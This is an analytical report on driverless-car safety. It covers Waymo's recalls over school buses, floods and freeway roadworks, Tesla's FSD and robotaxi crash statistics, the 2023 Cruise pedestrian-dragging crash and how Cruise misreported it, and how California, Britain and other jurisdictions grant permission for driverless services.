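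In this case, the software's first action was correct, and a remote agent's mistake undid it. Changing how the software ranks its priorities would not have prevented that. Waymo would also have to improve what the agent sees or how the agent is trained, or change how much weight the car gives the agent's answer. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance, and the agency's definition of the system under investigation includes equipment and software outside the car. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause.

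Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Austin's schools recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo claimed in December that its update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. The Austin totals are not enough to test that claim, because human drivers also meet far more buses. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter for both groups. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each of its cars had met a stopped school bus.

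On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Neither point is decisive. Most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate per encounter had dropped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, the period after the fix lasted about a year, and schools were by then watching for Waymos. But an effective and complete fix should have left few incidents of any kind. Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging, although they include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it. The first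 event that Waymo linked to the fault led to no citation.

### What 3,000 clean encounters would prove

By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in 1,000 encounters. With one violation, it would need about 4,700 encounters in total.

Waymo's cars could meet that many buses quickly. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote in January 2026 that they safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). If they have 3,000 encounters a week, the test would take one week.

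But 1 in 1,000 is a weak target for a fleet of this size, because it would allow three violations a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, the cars would have met about 27,000 buses in the roughly nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use. The 12 citations would then amount to one violation in 2,250 encounters, so the faulty software would already have met the target. It would also have had about a 26% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a violation. These figures are rough, because citations miss some violations and Peña's "encounters" may include buses for which a car need not stop. If only a third required a stop, the rate would be 1 in 750. A target of 1 in 10,000 would be more useful, but showing that the cars meet it would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks at the assumed pace, and Waymo may have changed the software again by then.

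Collecting the encounters safely is harder. Ordinary driverless service is the fastest way, but it exposes children to the fault the test is meant to detect. The encounters also need an independent count, because a car that misclassifies a school bus as a lorry may not log an encounter, and Waymo's own records could then miss its worst failures. The bus in the NTSB case had cameras that film passing cars, and a school district could use such footage to check Waymo's count.

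A trained driver at the wheel can brake if the car starts to move too soon. This is much safer but slower. If 50 such cars each met one stopped bus per school day, they would need 60 school days to reach 3,000 encounters.

Waymo could also stage encounters with borrowed buses on closed ground. One every five minutes would add up to 3,000 in 250 hours. Most would be nearly identical, though, and repeating the same layout a thousand times would reveal little about how the cars respond to a bus that appears from a side street. Staged tests are better for testing awkward layouts than for estimating a failure rate. Waymo and Austin's schools collected school-bus data together, The Washington Times reported.

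Simulation is the cheapest option. Engineers can replay recorded encounters through the new software and see whether it still drives on, without endangering anyone. This is a good test of whether a particular fault has been fixed, but it would not have caught the January incident unless the simulation also included remote agents who sometimes give wrong answers. Waymo reported "successful validation" of its November update but did not give the number of encounters in the filing. A convincing case would combine simulation and staged tests before release with independently checked encounters on the road afterwards.

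### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a lane they had identified as possibly impassable. The recall covered 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, so the fault had probably existed for years, through many millions of miles in places where deep water on a fast road is rare.

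Waymo restricted where and when its cars could run the same day, changing their maps and adding weather controls to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. These limits did not correct the faulty decision, so a car that reached deep water could still drive into it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists the final remedy as still under development, and NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

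The restrictions failed after about a month. In May, videos showed two Waymos stopped in flood water in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company suspended service in Dallas, Houston, Austin and three other cities. Waymo had thought it could repair the software without interrupting service, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The article also says the San Antonio car entered the water at roughly 40 mph, but according to Waymo's filing, that was the speed limit and the car had slowed. Restrictions based on weather and maps work only if someone can predict where the water will be. Suspending service avoids the need for that prediction, but it leaves the whole city without Waymo's cars until the rain has passed.

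### Freeway roadworks

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its favourable crash comparisons exclude freeways, so they are little evidence that this part of the service is safe. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

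Waymo filed the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on 17 June for 3,871 cars, and gave two causes. Some cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, and in others the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a rule that is sensible by itself overrode a more important one.

Waymo had stopped its freeway service in May. An amended filing that NHTSA published in July describes a broader fix than the one for floods. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, prioritise them over other hazards and slow the car when it might already be in a work zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. All the cars had the update by 29 June, and public freeway rides later resumed, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos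 are starting to run on freeways again*.

Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymos failed to recognise freeway lanes that crews or police had closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three days later three more cars drove into a coned-off work area. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury. These figures come from Waymo's next recall filing, as reported in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

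On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from all of the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were at work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department was also responding to an incident unrelated to roadworks on 6 November, when a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, whereas federal law lets its cars run while the investigation continues. After the ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets.

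Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the permanent remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The other followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo had stopped at the officer's signal, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Its software did not keep the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight, so when the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished an update for this fault on 6 November.

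### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo has not recalled its software over the crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when one of its cars braked to under 6 mph before hitting a child. Using a model, Waymo estimated that a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, and it called the difference evidence of a "material safety benefit", according to Education Week. If the model is right, the benefit was large, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed and is more than five times as high at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

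The argument takes the car's initial speed of about 17 mph as given. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It is also looking at whether the car kept to the speed limit and what it did after the impact. The NTSB has opened its own investigation.

By a rough calculation, Waymo's car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph, so the square fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253, enough to stop a car travelling at just under 16 mph. The human driver in Waymo's model reacts later and slows only to 14 mph over the same stretch, a drop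 of 17² − 14² = 93, which would be enough to stop from about 9 mph. The software's quicker reactions would therefore have let it approach roughly 6 mph faster than the human and still stop in time.

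## Tesla's supervised driving and its robotaxi service

Tesla sells software that can do most of the driving that Waymo's driverless cars do, but only while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. Tesla calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and classes it as a Level 2 driver assistance system. The company also runs a robotaxi service in which the same technology drives alone. Tesla therefore claims both that a car is safer when FSD drives and a person supervises, and that the technology can drive safely without the supervisor. Evidence for the first claim is weak support for the second, because a good supervisor prevents crashes that the software would have had by itself.

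Until 2024, FSD relied on thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Version 12 replaced them with a single neural network that turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration, as Nebot and Berrio Perez explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Developers usually train such a network in two steps. It first learns to copy good human drivers from recordings, which contain few emergencies. Developers then train it on unusual situations, some of them simulated, and reward it for keeping larger safety margins.

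### Watching the driver

A camera in the cabin and a sensor in the steering wheel check whether the driver is paying attention. The software works out where the driver is looking partly from their eyes and head position. If the driver stays inattentive, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings, tells the driver to take over immediately and finally slows to a stop, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval. The camera can detect whether someone is facing the road, but not whether they are thinking about something else.

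Attention fades because a driver supervising FSD has almost nothing to do. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, the driver watches for about 33 hours between mistakes and then has a few seconds to notice the next one and react. Better software makes mistakes rarer, which encourages drivers to rely on it too much.

Tesla argues that drivers supervising FSD stay alert. A comparison of 28,307 lane changes in Europe found that people supervising FSD checked a mirror, window or screen before 92.4% of moves to the left, compared with 90.7% for people driving by hand. For moves to the right, the figures were 91.8% and 81.4%. These were Tesla's engineering cars, though Tesla says that people who weren't trained safety drivers gave similar results on demonstration drives. Also, drivers have a reason to look around when changing lanes, whether or not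 they are alert at other times.

The dossier also covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America over two months. In 2.5% of them, the car had warned the driver in the previous seven seconds to look at the road or hold the wheel. That amounts to 13 million lane changes, though Tesla takes the low percentage as proof that drivers were attentive. The company has asked European regulators to let FSD begin manoeuvres regardless of such warnings.

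Tesla also reports a third as many signs of drowsiness per highway mile with FSD as without it. But if the detector relies partly on how a person steers, it will miss some drowsy drivers when FSD is steering.

### The recall and the investigations

In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars over Autopilot, its older and simpler driver assistance system, to make drivers pay more attention while using it. Since 2021, US regulators had been investigating crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on. If the driver's account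 is right, the software didn't stop for the closure, and the monitoring system didn't stop the car when he fell asleep. One crash can't show whether the recall worked. That would require comparing Autopilot's crash rates before and after the recall.

NHTSA is also investigating FSD itself. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports that in October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million cars that may fail to obey traffic signals and stop signs. In March 2026 it moved another inquiry, covering about 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. This inquiry concerns whether FSD detects when glare or dust has impaired its cameras and warns the driver properly. According to Digital Trends, it followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

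The agency also sends teams to investigate individual crashes. Since 2016, it has opened nearly 50 of these investigations into Teslas that may have been using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman.

In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in Tesla's federal filings. Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* describes two fatal crashes from that year's filings. Tesla listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in both. In May, a Model 3 on a Florida interstate hit an overturned truck before dawn, killing two passengers and a man who had stopped to help. In September, a Model Y in El Dorado Hills, California, left the road, hit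 a tree and caught fire, killing three of the four people inside.

That label means only that Autopilot or FSD was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile in that time. Tesla gave the same label to an August crash in New Jersey, in which a Model Y crossed the median and killed an oncoming driver. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* notes that the driver may have taken over before the car left the road. Tesla withheld its description of the crash, the software version and whether FSD or Autopilot was meant to work on that road.

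These deaths do not show whether FSD is safer or more dangerous than human drivers. If FSD matched the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the 9.48 billion miles driven with it in North America in a year would involve about 104 deaths. The cases in the news cannot establish that FSD does better than this, because they are not a complete count and some may involve Autopilot.

### Six million miles between collisions

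Tesla's main evidence is the average distance its cars drive between collisions. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the figures from October 2026 for the previous twelve months in North America:

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 6.01 million | 1.76 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.03 million | 0.69 million |
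| Tesla driven by hand, without them (pre-2014) | 0.85 million | 0.29 million (estimate) |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 0.66 million | 0.23 million (estimate) |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar device. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 5 mph almost instantly without setting off such a device.

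Tesla claims that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. A modern Tesla driven manually already goes 3.1 times as far between major collisions as Tesla's estimate for the average US vehicle, and one using FSD goes about 3.0 times as far as the manually driven one.

The first factor is unrelated to FSD. The average North American vehicle is 12.6 years old, and many lack automatic braking. Tesla also counts its own cars' crashes when an airbag deploys, while its US average uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. That average counts every vehicle involved, so a barely dented car can raise it. People don't report some crashes to police, which biases the average downward. The US average for minor collisions is even less reliable, because Tesla estimated it by assuming that the whole country has the same ratio of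 minor to major collisions as its own manually driven cars.

The second factor is a better guide to whether FSD helps, and Tesla calls it the most direct comparison. Both groups are Teslas whose sensors record collisions in the same way, and Tesla counts every collision regardless of fault. The company says it spent months auditing the data behind its European application with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In Europe, it reports 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD than in hand-driven Teslas over 63 million miles of customer driving, according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026).

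Differences in the types of road driven explain part of the gap. In 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of miles driven by hand. Major collisions are about three times as frequent per mile off the highway as on it, according to figures from Tesla's November 2025 report cited in Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*. At that ratio, more highway driving alone would make FSD look 1.2 times safer, leaving a gap of about 2.5 times. Tesla's figures for each type of road also show fewer major collisions with FSD, from 40% fewer on local streets to 69% fewer on arterial roads. But these figures cover FSD only in cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the hand-driven group appears to include older cars.

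Another problem is that Tesla attributes a collision to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before impact, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD gets into a dangerous situation and the driver takes over six seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as one by a hand-driven car. Koopman argues that drivers can need longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. Even so, the five-second rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap. FSD had 1,579 major collisions, and hand-driven Teslas would have had about 3,900 over the same distance after the correction for road mix. To explain the whole gap, Tesla would have to have misattributed about 2,300 FSD collisions, more than the number it attributed to FSD.

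The hardest bias to measure comes from drivers choosing when to use FSD. They may switch it off in heavy rain or at an awkward junction, and Koopman cites reports that it turns itself off in sun glare. Those more dangerous miles count as hand-driven. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot control for weather, traffic or time of day across its fleet. Differences in driving conditions could explain the whole remaining gap only if they made hand-driven miles about two and a half times as dangerous as FSD miles on the same kinds of road.

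Koopman thinks the figures are too biased to be useful, and that FSD could even be more dangerous than driving by hand. That seems too strong for the comparison within Tesla's fleet, where several biases would have to add up to a large effect. A supervised car probably has fewer airbag crashes in the conditions where people choose FSD, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Tesla could measure it by enabling FSD on randomly chosen days for owners who agree to take part. Deaths would need a separate count, because the report leaves them out and the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that sends the data.

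### From supervised to driverless

FSD's published rate of one major collision per 6 million miles measures the software and the driver together. Suppose, for simplicity, that every major collision follows a software mistake that the driver fails to correct. If drivers catch 90% of such mistakes, the software alone would have a major collision about every 600,000 miles, slightly worse than Tesla's US average. If they catch 99%, it would have one about every 60,000 miles. Estimating the software's own collision rate would require knowing how often drivers prevent a crash.

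Tesla trains the test drivers in its European fleet to intervene as little as possible, so the fleet's results may hint at how FSD performs with less human intervention. On local streets, automatic emergency braking came on 683 times per million miles with FSD, compared with 654 times in Teslas that customers drove by hand. The FSD figure comes from only 37 activations in 54,000 miles. On larger European roads, emergency braking was at least 70% less frequent with FSD than by hand. In North America, where customers supervise FSD, the rate on local streets was 84% lower with FSD than by hand.

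Tesla also reports that its European engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles without a collision caused by FSD. At the North American collision rate for manually driven Teslas, a fleet would have about a 31% chance of driving that far without even a minor collision from any cause.

### Robotaxis with a monitor on board

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with Model Y cars and invited passengers. An employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. Within weeks, videos showed cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, and NHTSA contacted the company. By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

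The news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles and crashed once every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) reported that this was four or eight times the human rate, depending on the benchmark. The lower multiple uses Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers, and the higher one uses a federal estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles.

Neither benchmark counts the same events as Tesla's federal reports. Two of the robotaxis hit something stationary while reversing at no more than 2 mph, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Few people would report such bumps to the police. IIHS judged only 17% of Waymo's driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about 2.4 would be reportable, or 3 per million miles, which is below the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study.

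The monitors could prevent crashes, which biases the comparison in Tesla's favour. The software alone would probably have done worse. A comparison with Waymo's raw reports avoids the mismatch with human crashes and is less favourable to Tesla. Tesla had 17.5 crashes per million miles, against Waymo's 7.4 up to 2024, when companies had to report even lighter contact. But Tesla's mileage is an estimate, and 14 crashes are compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 29 per million miles. The evidence is too weak to say whether the monitored robotaxis were more dangerous than human drivers.

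These crashes were even harder to judge because NHTSA, at Tesla's request, had withheld the company's crash descriptions as confidential business information. Outsiders could see, for instance, that a car had crashed during a right turn, but not what had gone wrong. In May 2026, the agency published unredacted descriptions, which showed that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor on board but no passengers.

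At Waymo and other companies, remote staff usually advise the software instead of steering the car. Tesla's remote drivers can move a car when its software cannot, but they also make their own mistakes. The software was at most partly to blame for these two crashes, but passengers need the whole service to be safe, including its remote drivers.

Among the other incidents described, two cars clipped the mirrors of other vehicles and one hit a dog, which survived. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider the Austin service a success and praise its handling of complex intersections, but they too are judging a system with a human monitor on board.

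### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla's figures for cars without a monitor begin on 22 January 2026. The company claimed 380,000 driverless miles by July, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By 18 October, the total was 3.1 million, so most of the miles had been driven since early September.

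Over that distance, Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist. The absence of pedestrian and cyclist collisions doesn't show an improvement, because human drivers would have had a 59% chance of having none. Their chance of having no injury crashes would have been about 1 in 9,000, which would be strong evidence of an improvement if Tesla counted these crashes the same way for its own cars and for human drivers.

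Tesla reports no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles, but it probably does not count robotaxi crashes the same way as human ones. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* explains that Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla therefore left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Its human benchmark is about 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to the 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin, which includes crashes that other people start. Under Waymo's rules, Tesla would have at least one injury crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have one or none about 0.1% of the time at Tesla's benchmark rate, but about 7% of the time at the IIHS rate for Austin, which includes only crashes that police recorded. The record is promising for injuries on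 the slow streets where these cars operate. For deaths, 3.1 million miles is about 1% of the distance a fleet would need to drive without a death to match the national rate.

### The Cybercab's eight crashes

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The next day, NHTSA said it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Regulators planned to review how Tesla had certified that the car met safety standards, according to Holt (2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*).

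By November, headlines such as Loynds' *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026) reported eight crashes in two months. Only four involved the robotaxi service, and one of those cars had a monitor on board when it drove into a water-filled pothole in August, before the public launch. The other three cars were driverless. A reversing car hit one while it was stopped, and a pickup truck ran into the back of another. The third caused its own crash when, with a passenger inside, it drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off a kerb at up to 3 mph. None of the four crashes caused an injury, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

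The other four crashes happened during tests of Cybercabs with steering wheels and human drivers. One Cybercab was recorded at 53 mph before it hit a car on a Philadelphia highway. Two other crashes, in Austin and in Lehi, Utah, caused minor injuries. Tesla redacted its descriptions of all four, and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* points out that the public therefore cannot tell who was at fault or whether the driver had intervened. These crashes are not evidence about the driverless service, but they may matter for its future because the tests include highways and the service does not. In the 43 robotaxi reports then available, the median speed before a crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph.

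Robotaxis can have few crashes and still drive dangerously, as with Waymo and the school buses. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing allegations that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones (AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*). None of the alleged incidents involved a collision or an injury, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*.

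On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether the total included supervised driving. Tesla's driverless counter had stood at 3.6 million miles on 25 October. To reach 10 million without supervised miles, the fleet would have had to average about 170,000 miles a day, more than twice its pace in late October.

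## The Cruise crash of 2023 and permission to run driverless cars

Neither Waymo nor Tesla needs federal approval for its driving software, but California requires a permit before a company can run cars without drivers. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had this permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that let it charge for rides. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permission to operate without drivers.

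Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the CPUC. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the reports' separate timelines and disputed some of their conclusions. He is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles.

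### The crash, second by second

The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

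| Seconds | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software orders the car to brake and steer right |
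| 0 | 18.6 mph | The car hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | rising to 7.7 mph | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. The prediction was right, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could lead to a collision. It checked whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's route, but not whether the Nissan might hit her.

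After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but it did not identify that as a person.

The car's software then had to choose between two kinds of stop. After a severe collision the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was, while after a milder one it would pull over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been in contact. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but its map mislabelled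 the edge of that lane, and the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise that someone was trapped. It stopped the car because one rear wheel was not turning in step with the others, which it treated as a problem with the vehicle. If the car had not stopped then, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

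### Would a human driver have hit her?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. That totals at least 3.1 seconds, but the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

A computer can respond faster than a person. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if its software had ordered it to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact. Koopman argues from this that the car could have stopped in time. If the software had to wait until she landed in its lane, it would have needed to respond instantly. But the Nissan's collision with her gave it about two seconds' more warning, so software that braked when a car hit someone in the next lane would have stopped in time. Exponent wrote in its summary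 that even this might not have prevented the collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own 0.78-second figure.

The decision to pull over is easier to judge, because Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, crediting the car with a computer's precision when it accelerates towards a pedestrian but allowing it a human's slow reactions when it brakes late.

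Cruise's driving record gave little warning that its cars might respond wrongly after a crash, a fault the company later recalled 950 vehicles to correct. According to Quinn Emanuel, the 2023 crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, people would have had about 1.7 such crashes over that distance, so Cruise's cars were not hitting pedestrians unusually often.

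### What Cruise left out

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. A bystander called the emergency services, but nobody at Cruise appears to have done so. The company at first classified the crash as minor. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and more than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met officials that day.

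At those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging themselves. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, including the one with the DMV, whose officials left without realising that the car had moved again. City officials saw the video clearly and asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it. Journalists saw a version that ended before the Cruise car touched her.

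NHTSA received the full video within hours. But Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency, which were due one day and ten days after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise was responsible for the first collision. The firm did not find that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. However, it was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

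The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023 because the company's cars might not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and because its silence about the dragging had made the cars harder to assess. Cruise had kept its fleet running for the three weeks between the crash and the suspension, although any of the cars might have made the same mistake.

Cruise also agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the CPUC. With the criminal fine, these penalties came to about $2.1 million. The woman received more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (Axios, 2024). General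 Motors, which had counted on self-driving technology to help double its revenue by 2030 (Fortune, 2024), stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### What a regulator needs to know

Before it would consider restoring the permit, the DMV asked why the crash had happened, what Cruise had changed and how it had tested the changes. It also asked whether it had been an unreasonable risk for the car to move again after its first stop. Before granting any permit, a regulator could similarly ask what the car does after it hits someone and when it waits for a person's advice.

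Koopman thinks a car should stay still after a collision until remote staff have had time to look. He suggests that Cruise's engineers may have chosen otherwise because the public had criticised its stranded cars for blocking streets. Regulators can also push companies to keep streets clear. From 2028, a California law will allow fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Half an hour is ample time to check under a car, but a limit of a few seconds would encourage the kind of hasty movement that injured the woman.

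Once cars are in service, a regulator needs prompt and complete accounts of serious incidents, mileage figures to calculate how often those incidents happen, and notice of software changes that could outdate earlier evidence. The Cruise case shows that access to a recording is not enough, because NHTSA had the full video but the written reports omitted the most important fact.

### Four systems of permission

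California, Britain, the European Union and China all require some form of permission before a driverless service can open, but they divide the work of approving it differently.

| | Who judges the evidence | What the company submits | Who is liable for a crash | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV; the CPUC for paid rides | Results from staged road tests, plans for emergencies, and crash and mileage data | Courts decide under ordinary injury law | The DMV restricts, suspends or revokes the permit |
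| Britain | The transport department, with local consent for taxi services | Evidence of safe and lawful driving, and of cyber security | The insurer pays the victim and can recover the money from whoever was at fault | The department suspends or withdraws permission |
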